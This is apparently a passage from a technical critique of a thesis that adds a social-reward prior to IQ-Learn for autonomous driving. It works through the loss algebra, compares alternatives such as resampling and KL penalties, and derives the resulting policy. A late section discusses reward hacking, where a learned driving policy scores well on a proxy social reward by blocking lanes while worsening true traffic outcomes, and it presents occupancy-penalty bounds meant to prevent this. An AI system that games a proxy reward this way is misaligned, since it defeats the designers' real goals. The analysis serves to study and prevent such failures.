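IQ-Learn does not store a reward, so Koev applies the social prior to the reward that its soft Q-function implies. The prior's effect therefore depends on the rest of IQ-Learn's loss. Multiplying out the combined loss gives a different account of the method from the one in the thesis.

### IQ-Learn's loss

Many earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning adjust a reward in an outer loop and, in an inner loop, train a policy to maximise it. Training the reward and policy together is often unstable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) avoids the inner loop by learning one function, Q, that determines both.

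Suppose the car is waiting at the line, and its Q-values are 3 for yielding and 1 for pushing. The maximum-entropy formula then gives a policy that yields 88 per cent of the time, and the soft value of the state is V = log(e³ + e¹), or about 3.1. The *implicit reward* of a transition from s to s′ is

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

If yielding has a Q-value of 3 and leads to a state worth 2.5, and γ is 0.9, the implicit reward for yielding is 3 − 0.9 × 2.5 = 0.75. Garg and colleagues prove that Q-functions and rewards correspond one-to-one, so searching over Q-functions doesn't exclude any reward.

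The search is for a reward under which the demonstrators outscore the learner by as much as possible, while the learner responds with its best policy. Since Q already gives the best policy, this contest reduces to minimising a single loss:

L_IQ = −E_D[r] + (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + E_D[r²] / (4κ)

Here E_D is the average over demonstrated transitions, s₀ is the starting state and κ is a positive constant. The first term raises the implicit reward of what the demonstrators did. The second lowers the value of the starting state, which prevents the reward from rising everywhere at once. The third penalises large rewards, whether positive or negative. With this penalty, the algorithm reduces the *χ²-divergence* between the learner's and the demonstrators' occupancy measures. This divergence is an average squared relative difference in how often the learner and the demonstrators visit each state-action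 pair.

Garg and colleagues show that the middle term equals the expected value of V(s) − γV(s′) over the transitions of any policy. If we average over the demonstrations, the γV(s′) parts cancel and the first two terms become −E_D[Q(s, a) − V(s)]. This is the average of −log π(a | s), so with these two terms alone, IQ-Learn would fit the recorded actions just as a behavioural clone does. The r² penalty adds knowledge of the dynamics, because it ties the Q-value in one state to the value of the next.

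IQ-Learn works well on standard tests. Trained on a single demonstration, its simulated humanoid scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 645 for the best of three competing methods. On a hopping task, its implicit rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. Garg and colleagues caution that these rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they do not transfer easily to a new environment.

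The paper's derivation and algorithm use the penalty r²/(4κ), but one of its tables gives κr². The two are equal at κ = 0.5, the value Koev uses.

### A penalty centred on the target reward

Koev adds one term to this loss:

L_total = L_IQ + E_D[(r − λR)²]

R is the target reward at the designer's social angle, and λ is the prior scale. The new term is smallest when the implicit reward of each demonstrated transition equals λR.

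Koev chose a squared penalty because the prior should be a soft preference. An absolute-value penalty would make the reward match λR exactly on most transitions and depart from it sharply on a few. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice, compares probability distributions, but rewards are not probabilities.

The square can also be read as a Gaussian prior on the reward. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the most probable reward given the demonstrations maximises the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior. The log of a Gaussian density with mean λR and variance σ² is −(r − λR)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Koev's term has a coefficient of 1, which corresponds to a variance of ½. The first two terms of L_IQ give the log-likelihood when the value term averages over the demonstrations.

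An ordinary prior enters this sum once, while Koev's enters once per transition. If the recordings contain the same state and action a hundred times, the Gaussian for that pair has a variance of 1/200. The weight of the designer's preference therefore grows with the amount of data, as it must for a normative prior.

IQ-Learn's own penalty is also a Gaussian prior, centred on zero. At κ = 0.5 the two penalties add up to 0.5r² + (r − λR)², which equals 1.5(r − ⅔λR)² plus a constant, so a designer who sets a target of λR gets a prior centred on ⅔λR. Koev describes the method in one chapter as shifting IQ-Learn's penalty to a new centre and in another as supplementing that penalty. The formula matches the second description.

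Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, makes the prior explicit and usually keeps the whole range of plausible rewards. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version in which the probability of a recorded action is proportional to exp(cQ*), where Q* is the ordinary optimal value and c is the confidence in the demonstrator's skill. The program then samples many rewards from the posterior. Koev considers this infeasible for continuous driving because each sampled reward requires solving the planning problem again.

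Koev keeps only the most probable reward, which loses any measure of uncertainty. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim recommended the same choice in 2011 after showing that the best policy for the posterior mean reward can contradict the demonstrations. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that most non-Bayesian methods also amount to searching for the most probable reward, under different priors.

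Priors centred on values other than zero have existed since at least 2012, although Koev says that the priors in this literature are typically uninformative, such as Gaussians centred on zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) gives the reward a Gaussian prior with a general mean. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) sets the mean to a "nominal" reward around which the true reward is uncertain. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes a version with a mean for every input.

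The 2012 and 2014 papers both rule out any reward that fails to explain the observed policy, so the prior only affects which of the remaining rewards is selected. If drivers push half the time, no choice of mean would produce a learner that yields nine times out of ten. In Koev's loss, a poor fit to the recordings adds a finite penalty, which a large enough λR can outweigh. The thesis is therefore new in using the mean to express what the designer wants, together with a loss that allows this preference to outweigh the recordings.

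### Targets with no social meaning

IQ-Learn has a non-zero target even without a social prior. Completing the square gives

−r + r²/(4κ) = (r − 2κ)²/(4κ) − κ,

so at κ = 0.5 these two terms draw the reward of every demonstrated transition towards 1, while the value term acts against them.

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) builds an algorithm on this observation. It penalises the squared reward on both the demonstrators' transitions and the learner's, which Garg and colleagues already did in practice for continuous control. With equal shares of the two kinds of transition and a penalty constant c, the loss becomes a regression with two fixed targets, 1/c for demonstrated transitions and −1/c for the learner's. The constant therefore sets the scale of the reward, and so the scale of Q. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a transition on an endless demonstrated path has an ideal Q-value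 of 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

Koev keeps IQ-Learn's penalty as a separate term to preserve a "theoretical bound" on the size of the reward. But the thesis applies the penalty only to demonstrated transitions, which leaves the reward with no lower limit. The optimal reward is then 2κ(1 − ρ/ρ_E), where ρ and ρ_E are the learner's and the demonstrators' occupancy of a state-action pair. If the learner takes an action twenty times as often as the demonstrators did, the reward at κ = 0.5 is −19. In LS-IQ, Al-Hafez and colleagues obtain a true bound, from −1/c to 1/c, only by including the learner's transitions in the penalty.

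The other detail is the value assigned to everything after an episode ends, which both IQ-Learn and Koev set to zero. Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that this can bias a learner towards ending or prolonging an episode. In their toy task, entering a forbidden area ended the episode, and the IQ-Learn agent often failed to reach its goal because the penalty for entering was too weak. At a crossing, the episode also ends when the car gets across. If the learned rewards for waiting are positive, the car may gain more by staying at the line than by crossing.

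In *RIZE*, Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) replace the fixed targets with two adjustable ones. During training, one target follows the average implicit reward on the demonstrators' transitions, and the other follows the average on the learner's. With three demonstrations, their algorithm was the only one of those compared to reach the demonstrator's level on the humanoid task. The algorithm also models the full distribution of returns, so the moving targets may not fully explain this result. In another task, performance gradually declined when they applied a target to only one of the two sets of transitions. Koev's prior also applies to only one set, the demonstrations.

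These targets all give every demonstrated transition the same value, so they have no social meaning and cannot favour yielding over pushing when the recordings contain both. Koev's target can favour yielding because R varies between transitions.

A closer precedent is *SPRINQL* (2024), which learns from demonstrators of unequal skill. It adds a reward regulariser to inverse soft Q-learning so that state-action pairs from more expert demonstrators receive higher rewards. Replacing expertise with a social score would closely resemble Koev's scheme. *SPRINQL* reports that its new objective lost useful properties of IQ-Learn until its designers modified it, so Koev's objective needs to be checked for the same problem.

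### Multiplying out the square

Koev does not multiply out the added term, but doing so takes only one line of algebra:

(r − λR)² = r² − 2λRr + λ²R²

The last part doesn't depend on what the network learns, so it has no effect on training. Adding the other two parts to L_IQ gives

L_total = −E_D[(1 + 2λR) r] + (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + (1 + 1/(4κ)) E_D[r²] + a constant.

This is IQ-Learn with two changes. Each demonstrated transition has a weight of 1 + 2λR instead of 1, and the penalty that pulls rewards towards zero is stronger. At κ = 0.5, the penalty's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

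The expansion applies to the χ² version that Koev uses. In the thesis, the first term of IQ-Learn's loss has an additional factor, φ′(r). This factor is 1 in the χ² objective of Garg and colleagues, where the penalty is a separate term. Koev's gradient formula also agrees with the expansion, because it splits into a part proportional to R and a part proportional to r.

At λ = 1, the terms that involve the demonstrations treat three kinds of transition as follows:

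| R | Weight on r | Preferred r from these terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | ⅓ |
| −1 | −1 | −⅓ |

The preferred reward is (1 + 2λR)/3. Plain IQ-Learn would use 1 in all three rows, so here the prior only lowers the reward of the less favoured transitions. A transition with R = −1 has a negative weight, so the loss falls as its implicit reward falls, and the learner moves away from what that demonstrator did. At R = −½ the weight is zero, and the recording affects the reward only through the pull towards zero.

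The prior mostly preserves IQ-Learn's most useful theoretical property. Garg and colleagues' argument for a unique solution requires a concave function of r at each transition, and the new expression is still concave. But their guarantee that the search has a single peak holds only where the reward is below the preferred value. If a new network starts with Q-values near zero and the car has three actions, V is log 3, so with γ = 0.99 the implicit reward starts near −1.1 on every step but the last. This is below the preferred value of 1 in plain IQ-Learn. With λ = 1, it is also below the preferred value of −⅓ for a transition with R = −1, and it is above the preferred value only when R is less than about −2.1. Training on such strongly disfavoured transitions starts outside the region the guarantee covers.

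### What λ controls

Koev introduces the quadratic penalty in its textbook form, where a strength λ multiplies the squared distance from the prior. In the method itself, λ is inside the square and multiplies the target. Raising λ from 1 to 5 therefore moves the target from R to 5R, but does not hold the reward more tightly to it, because the coefficient of the square remains 1.

Describing λ as a strength is still partly right. As λ grows, the weights become roughly proportional to R, and the imitation term's contribution of 1 matters less. Larger rewards also make a maximum-entropy policy less random, because the bonus for randomness stays fixed. Increasing λ should therefore influence the car's behavior more strongly, although it changes the size of the reward as well as its social content.

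Setting λ = 0 in the formula leaves E_D[r²] in the loss, so it does not give back standard IQ-Learn, as the thesis states it does. The penalty becomes three times as strong, equivalent to setting κ to 1/6, and the preferred reward for a demonstrated transition falls from 1 to ⅓. If the program skips the term when λ is zero, the thesis's claim holds at exactly zero, but even a tiny positive λ brings back the full additional penalty.

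This affects how to interpret comparisons between a regularised car and a plain one, including Koev's sweep over λ. The two cars differ in their social target and in how strongly the loss shrinks their rewards. A fairer baseline would keep the added term and set R to zero.

A designer could easily repair the loss by replacing IQ-Learn's penalty with (r − λR)²/(4κ) instead of adding to it. The weight is then 1 + λR/(2κ), the penalty keeps its original strength, and λ = 0 gives the standard algorithm. Putting λ in front of the square, as in λ(r − R)², also makes the term vanish at λ = 0. This gives the same weight as Koev's version, 1 + 2λR, and makes λ measure how strongly the prior constrains r.

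### The alternatives that Koev rejected

Koev considered two other places for the prior. The *Bellman target shift* replaces the implicit reward r with r − λR in the first term of IQ-Learn's loss. Koev compares this to potential-based shaping, but says that shaping's guarantee of an unchanged policy doesn't carry over when the learner is recovering a reward. The guarantee would not apply in ordinary reinforcement learning either, because λR generally lacks the required form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

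Koev's main objection is that the r² penalty causes a problem whether or not the shift is applied to it. Applying the shift would penalise large values of λR, which the designer has fixed, and would undermine the control on the learned reward. Leaving the penalty unshifted would make the loss internally inconsistent. Koev also expects the shift to work only in a narrow range of λ, because a larger λ would let the social signal overwhelm the demonstrations and a smaller one would have no noticeable effect.

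In the χ² case the algebra does not bear this out. If the shift applies only to the first term, then −E_D[r − λR] is −E_D[r] plus a fixed number, and the gradient does not change. The social prior then has no effect at any λ, so it cannot overwhelm anything. If the shift applies to the penalty too, the loss is

−(1 + λR/(2κ)) r + r²/(4κ)

for each demonstrated transition, again leaving out constants. This is the repaired version of Koev's own method. Its penalty acts on the gap between r and λR, and so does the term that Koev chose. The two versions differ only in the size of the weights and the strength of the pull towards zero. Both depend on the scale of R, so neither spares the designer the work of calibrating λ.

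The other alternative is to resample the demonstrations, drawing each transition during training with a probability proportional to exp(R/τ), where the temperature τ sets how sharply the sampling favours high scores. With τ = 0.5, transitions with R of 1, 0 and −1 appear in the ratio 7.4 to 1 to 0.14. Koev's implicit weights for them at λ = 1 are 3, 1 and −1. When R/τ is small, exp(R/τ) is close to 1 + R/τ, which matches Koev's weight if τ = 1/(2λ), so the two methods treat the reward term in nearly the same way when the prior is weak.

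Koev gives three reasons for rejecting resampling:

- **It gives no signal about the reward itself.** Resampling changes how often the network sees each transition, while the added term tells it what the reward should be. In the expanded loss, however, R appears only as a weight on r.
- **It discards skill.** An egoistic driver may change lanes expertly and have a low social score, and sharp resampling would all but remove that recording. Under Koev's loss the same recording can receive a weight of zero, or a negative one that teaches the car to avoid the manoeuvre.
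- **It wastes data.** Concentrating on a few transitions makes the gradient noisier. A standard measure of the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. For equal numbers of the three kinds of transition, the resampling weights leave an effective 44 per cent of the data, and Koev's weights leave 27 per cent.

The last comparison covers only the part of the loss that is linear in r, and the remaining parts favour Koev's added term. Resampling would also change how often each transition enters the r² penalty. The added term leaves that penalty uniform, so a transition that the prior disfavours still helps the network link one state to the next. Resampling also puts more weight on the log-probability of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), whereas Koev's term puts it on the implicit reward, Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

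Koev is therefore right that the method differs from resampling. But the claim that the network learns the physics of driving equally from every transition, while a separate signal selects the social style, is true only for L_IQ alone. Training follows the gradient of the total loss, where the social score determines how much each demonstration counts and in which direction.

### Returns as targets for single steps

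So far R has been the target reward for a single step. In the experiments, Koev instead computes R from *cumulative returns*, the discounted sums of the own-task and social scores over many steps. Koev argues that returns are a better match than single-step scores because the implicit reward inherits the scale of the Q-values, which are themselves cumulative.

The subtraction in the implicit reward removes most of that scale. If every step gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99 and no entropy bonus, then Q and V are both 100, but r = 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. With κ = 0.5, IQ-Learn also pulls the reward of demonstrated transitions towards 1. The single-step scores in the simulated intersection, such as 0.4 for standing still near two vehicles, were already about the right size. Koev adds that the term is a preference among rewards, not a claim that the true reward is R. That is reasonable, but the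 size of the target still determines the weights.

The thesis does not define whether the return stored with a transition runs from that step to the end (a *return-to-go*) or covers the whole episode. If it is a return-to-go, the targets count the same reward repeatedly. A reward at step k, counting from 0, is part of the return from step 0, from step 1 and so on up to step k. Summed over the episode, it counts k + 1 times:

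Σ_t γ^t G_t = Σ_k (k + 1) γ^k r_k

where G_t is the return from step t and r_k the score at step k.

Replacing each step's reward with its return-to-go can reverse a preference. In the five-by-five grid, the own-task score is 10 for arriving and −1 for each step. Ignoring discounting, a car that crosses in four steps earns 6, and one that waits four steps first earns 2. With returns-to-go, the direct crossing earns 4 × 10 − (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 30, and the delayed one earns 8 × 10 − 36 = 44. A car that maximised the sum of these targets would wait, even at a social angle of 0°.

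Koev's car with a 0° target nevertheless crosses this grid without stopping. The weights may explain this. At the starting cell, moving forward can lead to a return of 6, while waiting leads to 5 at most, so at λ = 1 the best recording of moving has a weight of 13 and the best recording of waiting has 11. A return-to-go measures how well things went after an action, so it is a sensible way to weight a demonstration, though a poor target for the reward of a single step. Using cumulative returns therefore makes more sense if the method is a form of reweighting.

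If the stored return covers the whole episode, every transition in a recording gets the same weight, whether the driver was braking skilfully or standing at an empty junction. The average returns of Koev's three experts in the simulated intersection show roughly what those weights would be at λ = 1:

| Target angle | Egoistic recordings | Prosocial recordings | Altruistic recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
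| 0° | 15.3 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| 45° | 8.3 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| 90° | −3.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

At 0°, the imitation term supplies only 1 of the 15.3 units of weight on an egoistic recording, and the prior supplies the rest. At 45°, the prosocial recordings outweigh the egoistic ones by only 7 per cent, so the prior mainly gives less weight to the altruistic driver, who rarely gets across. At 90°, the average egoistic recording has a negative weight. The egoistic driver gets across more often than the other two, so the altruistic target pushes the car away from the recordings with the most completed crossings.

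## What does the learner optimise once the prior is added?

The weights on the demonstrations describe how each training step treats a recording, but they do not show which policy the learner ends up with, because the value term and the r² penalty counteract the weights as the policy changes. We can work out that policy directly using a theorem from 2016.

### Imitation as matching visits

A policy's *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a) is how often it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to one. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that infers a reward by maximum-entropy IRL with a convex regulariser ψ on the reward, and then runs reinforcement learning on the result. They prove that the final policy is the one that minimises

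d(ρ, ρ_E) − H(π), where d(ρ, ρ_E) = max_u { E_E[u] − E_ρ[u] − ψ(u) }.

Here H is the policy's entropy, ρ_E is the demonstrators' occupancy measure, E_E is an average over the demonstrators' visits, and E_ρ is an average over the learner's. The divergence d is the maximum, over all rewards u, of the demonstrators' advantage over the learner under u minus the penalty ψ(u).

The regulariser ψ therefore determines how the learner's departures from the recordings are measured. If ψ is constant, some reward can magnify the slightest difference without limit, so the learner has to match the demonstrators' visits exactly. The inferred rewards are then the Lagrange multipliers of the constraint that the two sets of visits agree. A quadratic ψ gives the χ²-divergence that IQ-Learn uses. Ho and Ermon's algorithm uses a regulariser that gives the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which never exceeds log 2.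 *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the equivalence in that form.

### Moving the centre of the penalty

These regularisers favour rewards near zero or treat all rewards alike, whereas Koev's favours rewards near a target. Neither Ho and Ermon nor Koev works out how the target affects the final policy, but the theorem covers any convex regulariser, and the derivation is short.

Replace ψ(r) with ψ(r − m), where m is any target reward, and write the inferred reward as r = m + u. The advantage that r gives the demonstrators splits into a part from m and a part from u, and the penalty depends only on u. The divergence becomes

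E_E[m] − E_ρ[m] + d(ρ, ρ_E).

The first term is fixed by the recordings. The final policy therefore maximises

E_ρ[m] + H(π) − d(ρ, ρ_E).

Once the prior is added, the learner does ordinary reinforcement learning on the target reward, with a bonus for randomness and a penalty for departing from the demonstrators' behaviour. The derivation assumes that the learner can represent every reward, and therefore can always represent m + u.

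At κ = 0.5, Koev's two quadratic penalties combine into 1.5(r − ⅔λR)² plus a constant. The target m is then ⅔λR, and a coefficient of 1.5 on the square gives a divergence of χ²/6. Koev's policy maximises

⅔λ E_ρ[R] + H(π) − χ²(ρ, ρ_E)/6.

Plain IQ-Learn at the same κ has no first term and gives χ² a weight of ½. Adding the prior therefore cuts the weight on imitation to a third, however small λ is.

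Here the policy maximises the designer's score, and explaining the data is only a penalty of limited weight. The reward at the optimum makes the same point:

r = ⅔λR + ⅓(1 − ρ/ρ_E).

The learner optimises a reward made up of the designer's target plus a correction, which lowers the reward for whatever the learner does more often than the demonstrators did. An engineer who inspects this reward to learn what the demonstrators valued would mostly see the designer's target.

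Potential-based shaping changes R without affecting the policy, because no action can change the total shaping reward. Kang shows that the first two terms of IQ-Learn's objective are the same for rewards that differ only by shaping. Only the penalty selects one of these rewards, and Kang describes this selection as a preference, not as identification of the true reward. Koev's prior moves that preference towards the designer's target, but it also changes the behaviour.

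The other harmless change is to add a constant to every R, provided that all episodes last equally long. Only differences in R then matter, so the negative weights on some demonstrations are less drastic than they look. But episodes at a crossing vary in length, so adding a positive constant to every step rewards a car for making the episode longer, and adding a negative one rewards it for ending the episode sooner.

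### A crossing with a single decision

The size of the effect is easiest to see in a crossing that consists of one choice. Half the demonstrators yield and half go first. The designer gives R = 1 for yielding and R = 0 for going. If the learner yields with probability p, then χ² = 4(p − ½)², and the policy maximises

⅔λp + H(p) − ⅔(p − ½)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = ⅔λ − (4/3)(p − ½).

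The learner yields 50 per cent of the time at λ = 0, about 62 per cent at λ = 1, and about 83 per cent at λ = 3. A designer who wants the car to yield 90 per cent of the time needs a λ of about 4.1.

Scoring the choices as 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 gives the same result. With the 0 and −1 scores and λ = 1, the demonstrations of going first have a weight of −1 in the expanded loss, but the learner still goes first 38 per cent of the time. The value term keeps the policy close to the demonstrations even where their linear weight is negative.

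The result depends strongly on how many demonstrators already behave as the designer wishes. The table shows how often the learner yields for different shares of yielding demonstrators, with the same scores and an entropy weight of one.

| Demonstrators who yield | λ near 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 83% | over 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 40% | 57% | 97% |
| 1% | 8% | 10% | 13% | 24% |
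| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first column, which includes no social preference, the learner still yields three times as often as the demonstrators, who yield 10 per cent of the time. The entropy bonus pushes the learner towards an even split between yielding and not yielding, and the weakened imitation penalty does little to counteract this. Plain IQ-Learn has the same tendency but yields only 22 per cent of the time here.

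This matters for competence because the entropy bonus makes rare mistakes more common, along with rare courtesy. If 1 per cent of recorded drivers brake too late, and R gives late and timely braking the same score, a learner with these settings brakes too late 8 per cent of the time. Giving entropy a smaller weight reduces the problem, as does having the car always take the highest-valued action instead of sampling.

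### Weak priors, strong priors and the edge of the data

Dividing the whole objective by ⅔λ does not change which policy is best, and it shows how λ sets the balance:

E_ρ[R] + (3/(2λ)) H(π) − χ²(ρ, ρ_E)/(4λ).

When λ is small, the second and third terms dominate, and the learner imitates in the blurred way shown in the table's first column. As λ grows, both terms fade and the learner approaches reinforcement learning on R. At a social angle of 90°, R contains no reward for getting across, so a strongly regularised car crosses only if crossing helps others or if the imitation penalty still has enough weight.

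The imitation penalty never disappears completely. The *support* of the demonstrations is the set of state-action pairs that the demonstrators visited. Outside it ρ_E is zero, and because χ² divides by ρ_E, any visit there makes the penalty infinite. The inferred reward for an action outside the support therefore has no lower bound. So if every recorded driver pushes through, no value of λ produces a car that yields.

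This limit protects some skill, because the learner cannot steer into a wall if no demonstrator did, whatever the social score of hitting it. But the support consists of single decisions rather than whole journeys, so the learner may combine one driver's braking with another's waiting in an order that nobody drove. It may also wait each time it returns to a situation where a demonstrator waited, although a longer wait moves its visits further from the demonstrators' and raises χ².

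Whether the limit exists depends on the divergence. When Al-Hafez and colleagues include the learner's transitions in the penalty, the χ² divergence compares the demonstrators with an equal mixture of demonstrators and learner, and they prove that it never exceeds ½. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also bounded. If a designer centred either regulariser on a social target, a large enough λ could make the learner take an action that never appears in the recordings. In Koev's version, unlimited negative rewards prevent such actions but also destabilise training.

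### Where training departs from the exact problem

The analysis so far describes the exact solution, which assumes unlimited data and a separate entry for every state and action. Ho and Ermon consider exact exclusion a defect in practice. A finite set of recordings leaves out most of the state-action pairs in a large environment, so a learner that avoided every unseen pair would avoid many of them only because the sample was small.

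A neural network assigns a Q-value to an unrecorded action by generalising from similar states. A network trained on examples of drivers yielding at 10 and 12 metres from the line will probably value yielding at 11 metres sensibly, but it may also give a high value to a similar-looking action that leads to a crash. The value term lowers the Q-values of unrecorded actions in recorded states, but a finite training run never takes them to minus infinity. The demonstration-based terms do not directly correct the network in states that the demonstrators never reached. Kang describes one remedy from offline IRL, which penalises high values outside the data.

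Koev's added term shows why this is a familiar difficulty. Since the implicit reward is r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), the term can be written as

(Q(s, a) − [λR + γV(s′)])².

This is the usual training loss of soft Q-learning, the maximum-entropy form of reinforcement learning, for an agent whose reward is λR. Minimising the regulariser alone is therefore reinforcement learning on the demonstrators' data. This kind of learning can overestimate the value of actions that are not in the data, and here the value term in IQ-Learn's loss has to counteract that.

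Randomness in the environment also changes what the learner optimises. Koev computes r from the recorded next state, not from an average over possible next states. Kang shows that squaring such an error adds the variance of γV(s′) to the loss, and this variance depends on Q, so it is not constant during training. Suppose that after the car brakes, the next state is equally likely to be worth 4, if the road is clear, or 2, if another vehicle appears. The variance of V is then 1, and the combined coefficient of 1.5 adds about 1.5 to the loss on that transition when γ is near 1. The network can reduce this added loss by giving the two states closer values, even though a careful driver should notice the difference between them.

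Plain IQ-Learn has the same bias, with a coefficient of 0.5, when it uses single recorded transitions. The bias disappears when transitions are deterministic, as in Koev's five-by-five grid, but remains in an environment where traffic arrives at random.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers of language models already use a close relative of this objective. They maximise a reward while penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy's choices and those of a reference policy:

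E_π[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

For a single decision, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in 2022 that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the likelihood, and the trained policy as the posterior. The demonstrators therefore supply the prior, and the designer's social score supplies the evidence. Koev instead calls the social score the prior and the recordings the data. Both descriptions give the same policy, because the two factors can be multiplied in either order.

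Jeon and colleagues connect the KL penalty to inverse reinforcement learning by showing that, for a maximum-entropy agent with reward log π_E, maximising return is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrators' policy π_E. If a designer adds a social score R to that reward, the agent maximises E_π[R] minus the KL divergence. The designer can therefore add a social preference by fitting the demonstrators' policy, taking its logarithm as the inferred reward, and adding R. Unlike Koev's loss, this method returns the demonstrators' policy when the weight on R is zero.

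The KL and χ² penalties differ most on rare behaviour. A policy that moves entirely to an action taken by a share q of the demonstrators incurs a KL penalty of log(1/q), or (1/q − 1)/6 under Koev's χ² penalty. At q = 10 per cent, the KL penalty is 2.3 and the χ² penalty is 1.5, but at q = 1 per cent they are 4.6 and 16.5. With a reward of ⅔λR, λ = 10 and one demonstrator in a hundred yielding, a learner with a KL penalty of weight one yields 89 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for Koev's learner.

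Whether the KL or the χ² penalty is better depends on why the behaviour is rare. If considerate drivers are scarce, the KL penalty lets the designer amplify their behaviour with a smaller λ. If the rare action is an error that happens to score well, the χ² penalty keeps it rare up to a larger λ.

The KL penalty used for language models compares the probabilities of actions, while Koev's χ² compares how often the policies visit each state and action, which depends on where repeated choices lead. Suppose demonstrators spend 5 per cent of their time waiting at the line, and are equally likely to wait or go whenever they are there. At each step, a car that waits forever chooses an action that demonstrators choose half the time, so its KL penalty is only log 2, or about 0.69, per step. Its visits are concentrated on a state-action pair that accounts for 5 per cent of the demonstrators' visits,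 so χ² is about 19 and the penalty, χ²/6, is about 3.2.

### When the social score is a stand-in

So far, R has been whatever the designer wrote down. The designer wants considerate driving, which R only approximates. Such an approximation is called a *proxy*, and a policy that scores well on the proxy but badly by the true standard is *reward hacking*.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask how far a policy can pursue a proxy before reward hacking occurs. They start from a *base policy*, which here would be the demonstrators' mixture. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In one of their examples, the true reward is short total commuting time, and average speed is a reasonable proxy in ordinary traffic, where the two go together. Reward hacking occurs when optimising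 the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy earned.

The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to disagree by any amount on pairs that the base policy never visits, and by a large amount on pairs that it seldom visits. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with an earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy, which only a rescaled copy of the true reward could meet.

Let T be the true reward, c its correlation with R, and σ_T and σ_R their standard deviations, all under the base policy. Let ΔT and ΔR be the changes in average reward when a new policy replaces the base policy. The bound is

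ΔT/σ_T ≥ (1/c) · (ΔR/σ_R − √((1 − c²) χ²)).

The guarantee follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. A policy whose visits differ from the base policy's by χ² can raise its score on the remainder by at most √((1 − c²) χ²), in standard deviations of the proxy, where c is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. The weaker the correlation, the closer the policy must stay to the base policy for the guarantee to hold.

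A three-option example illustrates the bound. Among the demonstrators, 49 per cent go first, 49 per cent yield once, and 2 per cent block the lane indefinitely. The true benefits to traffic of these options are 0, 1 and −1, but the designer's score rewards standing still and so rates them 0, 1 and 2. Because blocking is rare, the correlation between score and true benefit is still fairly high, at 0.69.

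| Policy (go, yield, block) | Average R | χ² | Guaranteed change in T | Actual change in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators: 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More yielding only: 20%, 78%, 2% | 0.82 | 0.34 | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| Koev's objective, λ = 3: 13%, 66%, 21% | 1.09 | 2.2 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Always block: 0%, 0%, 100% | 2.00 | 49 | −1.78 | −1.47 |

The second policy moves away from the demonstrators only where the score is correct, and the bound guarantees an improvement. Koev's objective doubles the average score but leaves traffic slightly worse off than the demonstrators do, because the increase in blocking outweighs the increase in yielding. Nearly half of the extra blocking comes from the entropy bonus, which raises blocking from 2 to 11 per cent even with λ near zero. Unrestrained reinforcement learning on R would choose the last policy.

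Koev's objective combines a proxy reward with a χ² penalty on occupancy measures, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, but their guarantee does not automatically apply to it. The bound ensures an improvement only if the gain in R is large enough relative to χ². How large the gain must be depends on the correlation, which the fixed weight of one sixth does not take into account.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their recommendation in traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood-glucose regulation and the training of a language model. In all four, optimising the proxy alone reduced the true reward below that of the base policy, and adding a penalty on differences in occupancy led to higher true reward than optimising without one. In some environments, a penalty on action probabilities was difficult to tune so that it prevented reward hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement. The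 χ² penalty was usually less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty and often led to higher true reward. These experiments used a base policy and a separate reward, so they support the form of the objective more than Koev's particular loss.

To rely on the bound for social behaviour, a designer has to know how strongly R correlates with good social behaviour, which requires measuring good social behaviour itself. People could rate a sample of recorded crossings, and the designer could compare their ratings with R. Even if the correlation is high over all driving, R and the ratings may still disagree at the crossing if most recorded steps take place on an open road. The guarantee also covers only an average, so a policy could satisfy it by giving way more often to most drivers while treating a few of them much worse.

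The bound protects competence only if T includes it. A designer can apply the theorem with own-task performance as T, but R must then correlate positively with getting across the intersection. In the average returns of Koev's three experts (egoistic, prosocial and altruistic) in the simulated intersection, R's correlation with the own-task return is 0.91 at a social angle of 45° and −0.90 at 90°, changing sign at about 64°. Three averages are a poor substitute for the correlation over single steps that the theorem requires, but they indicate that the theorem would stop protecting driving skill well before the target becomes fully altruistic.

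## How well did the social prior work in simulated driving?

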